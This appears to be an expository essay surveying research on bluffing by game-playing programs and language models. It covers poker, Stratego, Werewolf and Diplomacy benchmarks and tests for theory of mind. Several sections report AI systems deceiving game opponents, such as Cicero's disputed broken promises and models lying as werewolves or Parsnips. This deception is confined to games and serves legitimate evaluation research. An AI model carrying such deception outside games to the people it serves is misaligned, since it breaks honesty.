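Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, trained neural networks to play Lerpa, a four-player card game. Each player gets three cards and decides whether to play the hand or fold. Those who play share the pot according to how many tricks they win, and any who win none pay a penalty. At first the learning program lost so often that it began folding every hand, and the researchers had to make it play its first 200 hands before it learned anything useful.

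Hurwitz and Marwala's main example of a bluff is a single deal that four programs played repeatedly. One of them, Randy, had a weak hand but played it. Roderick, which had a high trump and an ace, folded. AIden had an even better hand, played it and won all three tricks. After many repetitions Randy started folding, and Roderick immediately started playing. Hurwitz and Marwala concluded that Randy had been bluffing and that the bluff had made Roderick fold.

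That may be an accurate account of Roderick's behaviour, but Randy gained nothing from it, losing to AIden every time and giving up the play once it had learned this. The example shows that one program's weak play could change another's decision, but not that the programs learned to bluff because they gained by it, which was the paper's more interesting claim.

Hurwitz and Marwala's general position was sounder than their example. They argued that a bluff is a way of maximising returns, not an "illogical" act, which Kuhn's mathematics had already supported. They added that anyone who insists bluffing is purely psychological would have to conclude that their programs had developed psyches. They also made the argument from predictability, claiming that static rules are "doomed to failure" because opponents learn to predict them. Cepheus is a counterexample, because its strategy never changes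 and predicting how often it will bluff barely helps an opponent.

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) counted bluffs in many more hands in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*. Leduc hold'em is a small form of poker with one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. The researchers used a full pack of 52 cards instead of the usual six. One player used CFR, and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from experience to estimate how much each move will earn. The two played 100,000 games against each other in training and another 100,000 for the analysis.

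The researchers defined a bluff in two ways. Under the simpler definition, it was a raise by a player with no pair and a card below a ten. The formal definition had two conditions:

- the hand is weaker than the average hand an observer would expect from a player who makes that move, and
- the move earns more on average than checking or calling would.

The full calculation was too demanding, so they approximated it by comparing each hand with the hands that had actually led to the same move. Under both definitions, a bluff counted as successful if the opponent folded immediately.

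| | Success, simple definition | Success, statistical definition |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN on both measures, although the paper shows the totals only in charts. Both players usually called bluffs made before the shared card appeared and usually folded to those made afterwards.

The simple definition is too broad. A nine is higher than most of the other cards, so a player who raises with it may just think she has the better hand. CFR's supposed bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines. Under the stricter definition, they were most common with fives, sixes and sevens, which suggests that some of those first counted were ordinary bets.

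Začiragić and colleagues took the similar success rates as a sign that bluffing arises from the game and not from the algorithm. The rates are weak evidence for this, because a bluff succeeds when the other player folds, so each algorithm's rate (36% for CFR, 34% for DQN) measures how often its opponent folded. The two had also adapted to each other throughout training. CFR was learning against DQN instead of a copy of itself, and the researchers acknowledged that it had not reached equilibrium. Still, regardless of the exact percentages, two very different methods both produced bluffs without being instructed to.

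### Bluffs that last for many moves

A bluff in Stratego can last for dozens of moves, while a poker bluff is over within a few bets. Stratego is a board game in which two players each have 40 pieces and try to capture the other's Flag. The players arrange their pieces in secret, and each sees where the other's pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players see them and the weaker one leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy captures it if the Spy attacks first. Any move may reveal something about a piece, so a player who wants a weak piece to pass for a strong one has to keep moving it as though it were strong.

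*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) described DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego entirely through self-play. The game has about 10<sup>535</sup> possible states, so no computer could hold a table of regrets for it, and DeepNash used a neural network instead. Simple self-play tends to cycle between strategies. In the marble game, a hider who favours odd teaches the guesser to say "odd", which teaches the hider to favour even, and so on. CFR deals with this by averaging its strategies over time, but that is difficult to do with a long series of neural networks.

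DeepNash's training method penalises a player for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes the learning converge. The strategy it converges to is not yet an equilibrium, because the penalty has changed the game, so the method makes that strategy the new reference and repeats the process. Perolat and colleagues demonstrated this with matching pennies. One player began by choosing heads 99.9% of the time and first settled at 89.6%. In a simple game like this, repeating the process provably leads to equilibrium, which here means choosing heads half the time.

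In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a piece ranked only 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent led it towards a Spy, expecting to capture a 10, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game DeepNash moved its real 10 as though it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked with an 8 and lost the 8. Perolat and colleagues call this "negative bluffing". It is the Stratego equivalent of playing a strong hand timidly, which counts as a bluff only in Sobel's broader sense.

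In a third deception, which took longer to work, DeepNash moved an unidentified Scout close to the opponent's 10, making it look like a Spy. A few moves later, this allowed DeepNash's 7 to capture a 5 that might otherwise have attacked the Scout and exposed it. DeepNash would also give up material to keep a piece's identity hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it assigned that move zero probability, presumably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

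Perolat and colleagues said they used words like "bluffing" and "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe DeepNash's play that way. DeepNash did not search ahead or keep an explicit model of its opponent. The researchers chose their examples from games they had recorded, so the examples show that such play occurred but not how often.

The 42 wins probably overstate DeepNash's strength. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The opponents also didn't know that they were facing a program whose strategy never changed, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues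 built a competing program, so they had an interest in making these points, but the championship results support their argument.

Their program, Ataraxos, played 20 games in 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom they describe as the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the games were independent, a player no better than Niemeijer would do this well less than 0.026% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach between games. But that should have helped him, since he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and he had three weeks to find a weakness.

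Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Like DeepNash, it learned through self-play, but it added a network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, and it used those estimates to search ahead before each move. The researchers found that when its play became less random too quickly during training, it improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

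Players noticed that Ataraxos moved its pieces in ways that made them hard to identify. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, and used others that people consider much too risky. Players also said that its opponents always seemed to make the moves it needed. This resembles what the mathematics of poker predicts. A program in self-play just counts how often a reckless bluff works, while people tend to remember getting caught.

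The same methods produced a program for Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side that rewards bluffing more. It won all four of its 50-game matches against three former world champions. Niemeijer lost the first of his two matches by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. In the second, he faced a version that also searched ahead. It arranged its pieces in the same way, so he was already familiar with its opening arrangements, but he lost by 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

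Self-play has continued to spread to other games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play a fast online war game. The program beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Those scores are evidence of strong play under uncertainty, but they don't measure how much the program bluffed.

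### Calculation and logic

Someone who believes that a logical machine cannot bluff can reply that none of these programs reasons logically, so they show only that calculation can produce bluffs. CFR adds up regrets, and DeepNash multiplies large tables of numbers. Neither derives its moves from axioms or has a symbol for a false belief.

The reply is correct about how the programs work. The narrow claim concerns logic-based programs, such as theorem provers, so nothing in the match record, including Libratus's wins, is evidence against it. The evidence against it comes from logic-based programs, such as the reasoner behind the robot guard.

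But anyone who replies this way gives up the broad claim, because every program in the match record follows definite rules. Cepheus is especially close to the machine the old argument describes, since its finished strategy is a fixed table that lists the probability of each move in each situation. A patient person with the table and a source of random numbers could play exactly as Cepheus does, much as Ruth's friend played from the instruction card. That person would bluff well enough that even an opponent who had memorized the table could not profit noticeably from it.

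The reply also does not support the argument from judgement, since Cepheus cannot adjust to the person it is playing, and neither could Ataraxos. Bowling said of opponents in the two-player game, "If they make mistakes, then what do I care?" A program that adjusted to those mistakes might win more from weak players, as Sandholm acknowledged, but a program can bluff without doing so.

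## Language models in games of bluff

Unlike the programs that learned through self-play, language models learned from text that included poker manuals, analyses of famous hands and forum arguments about when to bluff. This training may help them if bluffing depends on understanding people. They can explain a bet in words, so researchers can compare the reasons a model gives with its moves. They can also play games in which a player has to mislead people by talking.

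### Playing without help

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, tested general-purpose models at two-player no-limit hold'em. Each model received a text description of the hand, chose a move and gave its reasoning, with no calculator or other tool. It played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised program that approximates equilibrium play. The researchers adjusted the results for luck. These are some of the losses, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

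| Player | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
| a player that always folds | 646 |
| GPT-4o | 649 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| a player that moves at random | 2,849 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost less than an eighth as much. Its loss was still heavy, since a strong professional typically wins about 50 thousandths per hand against ordinary opposition.

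GPT-5.3's betting revealed how strong its hand was. When its opponent opened with a raise, it raised again only with the best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent would soon learn that a second raise meant strength and would fold to it. Provost and colleagues found that the models varied their moves much less than GTO Wizard AI did. The models seemed to choose the best move for the cards they held, without accounting for the other hands they could have held after the same betting. Sandholm had warned against this when he explained why a program cannot solve one poker situation in isolation.

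The argument from predictability therefore applies better to these models than to Cepheus, whose fixed table contains the right mixture of moves. A language model can explain why a player should mix bluffs with bets on strong hands and then fail to do so in play.

The match scores don't show how much the models could lose through this failure, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. Likewise, Ruth's failure to bluff in Kuhn's three-card game loses her nothing until Sam notices and starts folding. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure this kind of mistake. They think the models are "likely highly exploitable", but they inferred this from charts of the models' moves and did not test the models against an opponent that tried to exploit them.

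TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day event for nine models by playing most consistently. Most of the models played well overall but struggled with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic.

### Reasons and moves

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the models' explanations as well as their results. Eight models played Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em against conventional poker programs, with 100 games in each pairing. Some of the larger models beat programs that had learned by trial and error, but all eight lost to the programs based on CFR. A few of those losses were too small to mean much. GPT-4o, for example, finished eight chips behind in Leduc.

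The researchers described a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model makes a different move from the one its reasoning supports. In one hand, the small model Qwen2.5-3B held a ten and a three. It reasoned correctly that the hand was weak and that it should fold, but then it raised.

To an opponent, that raise would look like any other bluff, because it was a bet on a bad hand that could have won the pot if the opponent had folded. But the model's stated reasoning was an argument for folding and contained no plan to mislead. Anyone who counted bluffs from the record of play would still include this raise.

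A model can also mistake a strong hand for a weak one. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand from the GTO Wizard tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four and had made three fours. The model wrote that it had a king and a queen and had missed completely. If it had bet for that reason, it would have been trying to bluff with a very strong hand. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits, or the reverse.

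Dai and colleagues tried to measure how common these problems were. They took 20 explanations from each of five models, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them from 0 to 2 for sound strategic reasoning, factual accuracy and agreement between the reasoning and the move. Agreement ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, so the moves usually matched the reasoning. Every model scored lower for factual accuracy, which suggests that factual errors were more common than moves that contradicted the reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored only 0.18 for accuracy in Leduc. The sample was small, though, and GPT-4.1-mini was itself one of the five models.

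Dai and colleagues trained a model on about 5,000 examples that paired a near-equilibrium move with a professional-sounding explanation, then trained it further with rewards for good moves. Its explanations became more like an expert's, but its calculations were still too inaccurate for it to compete with the best programs. A fluent explanation of a bluff is therefore weak evidence that the model bluffs at the right times.

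### Notes on an opponent

The models in these tests had no lasting record of how their opponents played. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, gave some models such a record and reported that it made them bluff for a different reason. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, played hold'em against each other. All but one session lasted 100 hands, and the other ended after 86 because only one player had chips left.

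In half the sessions, each player had a file in which it could write notes between hands and read them later. In the other half, Lin and Hou told the players not to create or open any files. In five of the ten sessions in each half, the players also received advice about odds, table position and starting hands.

Claude Sonnet then graded the notes for how fully they modelled an opponent:

| Level | What the notes contain |
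|---|---|
| 0 | nothing about a particular opponent |
| 1 | a frequency, such as "folds 30%" |
| 2 | a trait, such as "aggressive player" |
| 3 | a prediction of what the opponent's actions mean in a given situation |
| 4 | a plan based on the opponent's habits |
| 5 | a view of how the opponent sees the note-taker |

Levels 1 to 4 describe how an opponent tends to play. Only level 5 requires tracking what the opponent believes, as in the note "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through."

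Lin and Hou also divided deceptive play into two kinds. A simple bluff was a raise with a weak hand, regardless of the opponent. In a bluff based on an opponent model, the player bluffed because it expected that particular opponent to fold. In one example, a player noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third of the four betting rounds. It later raised with a nine and a six in three rounds in a row until its opponent folded.

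| Notes | Poker advice | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| yes | no | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| no | yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| no | no | 19.8% | 0% |

The players with notes usually began with labels such as "aggressive player" and moved on to predictions by about the fifteenth hand. Those without notes stayed at level 0 throughout. Lin and Hou concluded that memory was necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, and that poker advice only improved how the players used it.

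This conclusion rests on grades of saved notes, and half the players were forbidden to save any. Their score of zero shows that they left no written model of an opponent, but they may still have formed one while playing. Lin and Hou reply that these players had equivalent information about the game in front of them and still developed no opponent models, but showing that would have required grading the players' reasoning during each hand. The zeros for deception may have the same cause, because the paper gives no procedure for deciding why a player bluffed.

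Lin and Hou's statistical test does not resolve this problem. They compared five sessions with notes against five without and reported a *p*-value of 0.008, the smallest their test can produce with groups of that size. This means the two groups did not overlap at all, which is what a measure that relies on notes would produce when one group has none. Their results table also gives a highest level of 3 for the players with notes and advice, but they write that individual players often reached level 5.

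The grading was fairly consistent. GPT-4o independently graded 127 sets of notes, matched Claude's grade exactly on 79.5% of them, and never differed by more than one level. But agreement between two models about what a note means doesn't show that the note affected a bet.

Lin and Hou tested that separately by comparing a player's betting before and after it first labeled an opponent, in 43 cases. The change was about twice as large as the change at arbitrarily chosen points in players without notes, although one of the statistical tests found no significant effect. Even a reliable difference would not show that the notes caused the change, because a player that sees Doyle fold twice might both write this down and start betting more against him. A better test would be to swap the players' files, or add a false note that Doyle never folds, and see whether the bluffs follow the notes.

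Many of the notes were also wrong. Of the 56 labels that Lin and Hou checked, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, not significantly better than chance. Stronger labels did tend to go with opponents who played more unusually. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been little difference to detect.

Lin and Hou say that the opponent models emerged without prompting, but they instructed the players who received no poker advice to track opponents. They also say that the players with notes departed from game-theoretically optimal play to exploit each other. However, they measured optimal play with a simple chart that recommends entering few pots, and they admit that good play at a table of three is much looser. Winnings can't show whether the notes helped players exploit opponents either, because no session included both players with notes and players without them.

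The players without notes still made simple bluffs in 14% to 20% of hands, so the models did not need notes to bluff. Among players who had poker advice, those with notes bluffed more often than those without. Among players who had no advice, those with notes bluffed less often.

### Expert rules with a model to apply them

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach to Lin and Hou. Their PokerSkill gives a model a lot of information about poker but none about the particular opponent. They attribute the models' poor results to difficulty choosing between principles: a model may have learned many relevant ones but fail to pick the one that should decide the present hand.

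Before each move, an ordinary program uses hand-written rules to sort the hand into one of 23 classes and the betting into one of about 60 patterns. It then selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players among the researchers and adds it to the model's instructions. The program also gives each hand one budget for attack and another for defence. A strong hand may support several large bets, while a middling one may justify calling only once. Past bets use up the budget, and the program decides which moves to offer based on what is left. The model picks one, and the program checks that it is legal.

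Much of the advice is about bluffing. The model is told to bet strong hands for value and weak hands as bluffs, and usually to check those in between. Von Neumann derived the same pattern for his simplified poker. In the last betting round, the advice is to bluff with hands that cannot win if the players compare cards but that contain a card the opponent would need for a strong hand. If Ruth holds the ace of hearts, for instance, Sam cannot have the best possible heart flush.

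Each version played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 without PokerSkill is the one that Provost and colleagues reported, and Li and colleagues ran the other tests themselves. The losses are again in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with standard errors:

| Player | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
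| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| no language model | – | 132 ± 19 |

The player in the last row used the PokerSkill rules and always took the first move on the list of permitted moves. It did as well as GPT-5.5 on its own. Combining GPT-5.5 with the rules cut the loss by more than half, so neither the rules nor the model alone accounts for the improvement.

The evidence that the language model improves on the rules alone is strong only for GPT-5.5, whose advantage is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. The figure is about one and a half for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than one for Opus 4.7, so those two models may have added little. The rules-alone baseline is also crude, because it takes the first permitted move and the program does not rank the moves. A fairer comparison would use a simple rule for choosing among them, or a much weaker language model.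 Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the expert rules from that of the model's judgement.

With PokerSkill, the model is rather like Ruth's friend with the instruction card, except that this card lists a few sensible moves and the model chooses among them. It chooses when to bluff, using the experts' judgment about which kinds of hand are worth bluffing with. The scores don't show how much of its performance comes from better bluffing and how much from reading the cards correctly.

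Dai and colleagues left even less to the model. Their system, ToolPoker, trains a model to query a conventional poker solver for the near-equilibrium move and then explain that move. ToolPoker played much better than unaided models, but the decision to bluff came from the solver.

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to help language models play games that included Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice. One model received an equilibrium strategy as a starting point, and another received running estimates of the opponent's style. The full SAGE system combined both and added suggestions about what the model might have overlooked in similar earlier games.

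In this form of Liar's Dice, each player rolls two three-sided dice in secret. The players take turns making higher and higher claims about all the dice on the table until someone challenges a claim.

Each version of the model played 60 games against each of six opponents with fixed styles. In Liar's Dice, these included one that bluffed heavily and one that was honest. The table gives average winnings per game:

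| Help | Leduc hold'em | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.778 | 0.217 |
| estimates of the opponent's style | 0.928 | 0.200 |
| equilibrium strategy | 0.953 | 0.394 |
| full SAGE system | 1.139 | 0.494 |

In Liar's Dice, the estimates of the opponent's style did not help on their own, whereas the equilibrium strategy nearly doubled the model's winnings. SAGE did better still, but over 360 games its lead over the model with only the equilibrium strategy could be due to chance. SAGE lost almost three chips per game when it played that model directly in Leduc hold'em. Suspicion-Agent, which makes a model reason about what its opponent thinks, won about as much as the plain model in both games.

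These results don't support the idea that a model needs to read its opponent to do well in a bluffing game, but they may partly reflect how poorly the models read opponents. Chen and colleagues found that an unaided model's estimate of the probability of an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation, which would make it a poor basis for a bluff.

### Misleading in words

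In poker, a model can deceive without saying anything. In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, players negotiate in private before they reveal their moves, so a player can promise support and then attack. Meta's program Cicero reached human level in 2022 by combining a language model with strategic planning. People have disputed whether its messages were deceptive. The moves alone cannot settle the question, because a broken promise looks the same to the victim whether the program's plan contradicted the message from the start or changed later.

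More recent tests often use Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know who their partners are and choose a victim each night. By day, all surviving players talk and then vote to remove a suspect. *Werewolf Arena* (2024) uses two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer, who can investigate other players, and a Doctor, who can protect them. A werewolf that claims to be a villager makes a false statement.

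In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to Game Arena, a public platform where language models compete. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a three-day tournament of two-player no-limit hold'em for the top eight models on the poker leaderboard, with the final on 4 February. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings, but the article appeared before the poker final.

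The two Gemini models held the top two places in Werewolf. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, credited them with noticing when a player's public claims did not match their votes, a skill that helps catch liars. Models in Game Arena play both villagers and werewolves, so a high overall rating does not show that a model deceives well. Kelly gave no figures for how often models bluffed in either game.

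A small tournament on the forum LessWrong separated the two abilities. The post *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals* describes a game in which the Carrots try to identify a hidden Parsnip. Five models played 250 games, and each model played 50 times on each side. The column headings in the post's table seem to be the wrong way round, because the text says that Grok 4.1 Fast was much better than the others as a Carrot and not significantly better as a Parsnip. If the text is right, these were the results:

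| Model | Wins as detector | Wins as deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 76% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 50% |

Grok was by far the best detector but only an average deceiver. Every deceiver faced the same five detectors, so the comparison between models is fair. With only 50 games each, though, the gap between Grok and Llama as deceivers could be chance. Four of the five models won much more often as deceivers than as detectors, but this may reflect the balance of the game more than the models' abilities, since deceiving may be easier than detecting. Grok's results are more informative because they suggest that a model can become much better at detecting deception without becoming equally good at deceiving.

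Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, argued that ordinary Werewolf makes it too easy to look perceptive. Every clue points towards one hidden side, so a model that has learned how suspicious people talk may do well without considering what any player wants. Mittal added a Jester, who wins by being voted out and so benefits from looking guilty. A werewolf that helps vote out the Jester gives the Jester the win.

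Three models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, played 60 games in all. The Jester won 60% to 70% of the games, and the werewolves never won more than 20%. When GPT-4.1 played the werewolves, they voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games.

Werewolves have less excuse for this mistake than villagers do. A villager may reasonably conclude that a player who behaves like a werewolf is one. The werewolves know that the player is not, so they have good reason to suspect a Jester. The models had this information but apparently did not connect the suspicious behaviour with what the player stood to gain from it.

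The Jester's success is weaker evidence of skill at deception, because win counts don't distinguish skilled play from clumsy play. A Jester can win by planning carefully around what the others will believe, or by talking clumsily among players who vote out whoever sounds odd.

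## Whether a bluff shows that the bluffer models its opponent's beliefs

A successful bluff can come from very different processes. When Ruth bets 80 chips on her missed flush and Sam folds, she takes the pot whether or not she has thought about what he believes. Sobel wrote that deception requires theory of mind. If that holds for machines, every program that bluffs well should have it, but we can't tell from a program's bets and folds whether it does.

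### Four explanations for one bet

At least four things could lie behind Ruth's bet:

| Explanation | Why Ruth bets |
|---|---|
| fixed equilibrium strategy | Her plan is to bet this hand with a certain probability, whoever sits opposite. |
| count of past actions | Sam has folded to 14 of her last 20 large bets. |
| prediction of the next action | Sam usually folds just after losing a pot, and he has just lost one. |
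| belief tracking | Sam saw her raise earlier in the hand and now believes that she has a pair of kings. |

A bet of 80 into a pot of 100 makes money if Sam folds more than four times in nine, so the count of 14 folds in 20 is enough to justify it. The other explanations lead to the same bet. An observer can tell the explanations apart only by changing something about Sam and seeing whether Ruth's bluffing changes too.

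If Sam changes his play and calls every large bet for the next few hundred hands, a player who counts will bluff less, while a player with a fixed strategy will keep bluffing at the same rate.

To tell whether a player is counting Sam's folds or predicting his next action, we have to change the order of his actions while keeping the totals the same. Suppose he folds 14 times in 20 on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday his folds come at random, and on Tuesday nearly all of them come just after he loses a pot. A player who only counts will bluff equally often on both days, while a player who predicts his next action will save her bluffs on Tuesday for the hands after his losses.

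Belief tracking is the hardest to isolate, because anyone who tracks Sam's beliefs will also predict his actions. The test has to change what he believes without changing anything he has done. Suppose Ruth notices Sam catch sight of her cards reflected in a window. His record is the same as before, so if she relies on that alone, she will still predict that he will fold. If she tracks his beliefs, she will realise that he knows her hand is worthless, and she will check. If she can tell that he misread the reflection and took her seven for a king, she should bet after all.

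Even this test could mislead, because a player who has met many peeping opponents may have learned only that people who glance at the window tend to call. The cue therefore has to be new to the player, and it is better to try several cues that have nothing in common except their effect on what Sam believes.

### Probabilities about cards

An equilibrium player doesn't need a model of its opponent because its guarantee holds against any opponent. In Kuhn's game, for example, Ruth's bluffing rate is the same whether Sam is timid or reckless.

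Many poker programs calculate probabilities for hidden hands, which can look like a model of the opponent. Suppose a program playing Sam's side of Kuhn's game has the 2 and has checked, and Ruth has bet. At equilibrium, a quarter of such bets are bluffs, so the program calculates a one-quarter probability that she has the 1.

This is a probability about a card, and it depends on an assumption about how Ruth plays. If Ruth never bluffs, the correct figure is zero, but a program that assumes equilibrium play will still calculate a quarter. The program's guarantee holds despite this mistake, because its calling rate limits its losses against any opponent, but it wins less from her than it could.

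DeepStack also kept probabilities for the hands it could be holding, even though it had access to its own cards, because the right bluffing rate depends on all the hands it would have played the same way. These probabilities describe what an ideal observer who knew the program's strategy and had followed the betting should believe about its hand. They come close to a second-order belief, but the observer is imaginary, so the probabilities stay the same even if the actual opponent wasn't paying attention during the last two bets.

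Ataraxos, a Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. An estimate that a certain piece is probably the Spy doesn't include what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's own pieces.

A program can therefore handle uncertainty about hidden cards correctly, and bluff at the right rate, without representing anyone's thoughts. It would fail the test with the window, because an ordinary equilibrium strategy is for a game in which Sam can't see the cards. Even if a camera recorded him looking at the reflection, the strategy couldn't use that information.

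### Machines that count

A machine can also beat people by counting, without any model of what they believe. Hagelbarger (1956), in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, described a relay machine he had built at Bell Telephone Laboratories to play matching pennies against people. He wanted it to adjust to a changing environment.

His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memo called "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine". According to Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly predicts whether a person will move a lever left or right, and then the person moves it. The machine scores a point if its prediction is right, and the person scores if it is wrong.

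Shannon's machine sorted the person's past behaviour into eight situations, defined by whether he won the last round, whether he won the one before, and whether he kept the same choice between them. For each situation, the machine recorded whether he then repeated his choice or switched. If he had done the same thing the last two times the situation came up, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

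Suppose Sam chooses left twice, loses both times and switches to right. Later he loses twice in a row with right and switches to left. The next time he loses twice with the same choice, the machine will predict a switch. If he switches seven times in ten in that situation, the prediction will be right seven times in ten. The machine makes this prediction without any record of why he switches.

LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's remark that the machine was aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than at von Neumann's. But Poe's schoolboy judged how cunning each opponent was, whereas the machine stored eight habits and had no measure of cunning. Its success depended on people being bad at choosing randomly. Bailey, who programmed a version of the machine, writes that Shannon built several to demonstrate this weakness. Bailey and Boing Boing both report that their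 versions are hard to beat, although these are impressions rather than match scores.

Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software and confirmed an old claim that Shannon's machine beats Hagelbarger's, even though it is simpler. They also wrote a simple predictor that beat both.

The same kind of memory would be enough to time a bluff. If Ruth had a relay box that recorded how Sam behaves after a loss, she could use it to decide when to bet a worthless hand. The box would predict his next action by keeping a separate count of his actions in each situation. But a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit habits can be exploited in turn. An opponent who knew the machine's rule could establish a habit on purpose and then break it.

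The program in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) is closer to Poe's schoolboy. Cognitive hierarchy theory holds that people differ in how many steps of "he thinks that I think" they take. The program uses this theory to build a model of its human opponent, which it keeps revising and uses to predict the opponent's next choice. The model includes a hypothesis about how the opponent reasons, so it is more than a table of habits. But a good prediction doesn't prove the hypothesis correct, since a habit and a chain of reasoning can lead to the same choice.

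### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

Researchers can't look up what Sam believed during a hand of poker, so they can't check a player's notes about him. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided this problem by having language models play against algorithms whose beliefs are numbers in a computer's memory.

The game was a form of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, 0 and 1. Both players choose at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. This is the marble game from Poe's story. Each main test of live play consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds. A player who chose by tossing a coin would average zero.

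Some opponents followed simple habits, such as win-stay/lose-shift, which repeated its choice after a win and changed it after a loss. Three others used recursive models of theory of mind. The level-0 opponent learned how often the other player chose each place. The level-1 and level-2 opponents assumed that the other player was also learning about them, and modeled that learning. Each of these three had a definite belief, expressed as a probability that the language model would choose 1, and a definite probability of choosing 1 itself.

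Suppose Sam is a seeker of this kind. He believes there is a 70% chance that Ruth will choose 1, so he will choose 1 himself with a probability of, say, 80%. The researchers could then measure three things about Ruth:

- her payoff
- how close her forecast of his action was to 80%
- how close her report of his belief was to 70%.

They measured payoff in live matches. For the forecasts and belief reports, they mostly used recorded histories, so that every model received the same evidence and no answer could affect what happened next.

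Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged −13.5 points per match as seeker against the level-2 opponent, winning only about 37% of rounds, and −14.4 as hider. After Xie and colleagues trained it on examples of good replies, it averaged +2.3 as seeker and −1.2 as hider. A player choosing by coin flip would average zero, so most of the improvement came from the opponent no longer outguessing it.

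A version trained to write out the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing also played better in both roles. The researchers gave this version six recorded histories of ten rounds each and compared its answers with a player that always answers one half. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better. It also includes a later test of the much stronger model GPT-5.4:

| Model and question | Model's error | Error of always answering one half |
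|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after training: what will the opponent do? | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training: what does the opponent believe? | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4: what does the opponent believe? | 0.027 | 0.013 |

The trained Qwen model therefore played better even though its forecasts and belief reports were less accurate than a constant answer. This is possible because the best move depends only on whether the opponent's probability of choosing 1 is above or below 50%. If that probability is 55%, a forecast of 95% is badly wrong but still leads to the right move. Xie and colleagues could not fully verify that the same version of the model produced both the live scores and the reports, which weakens the comparison.

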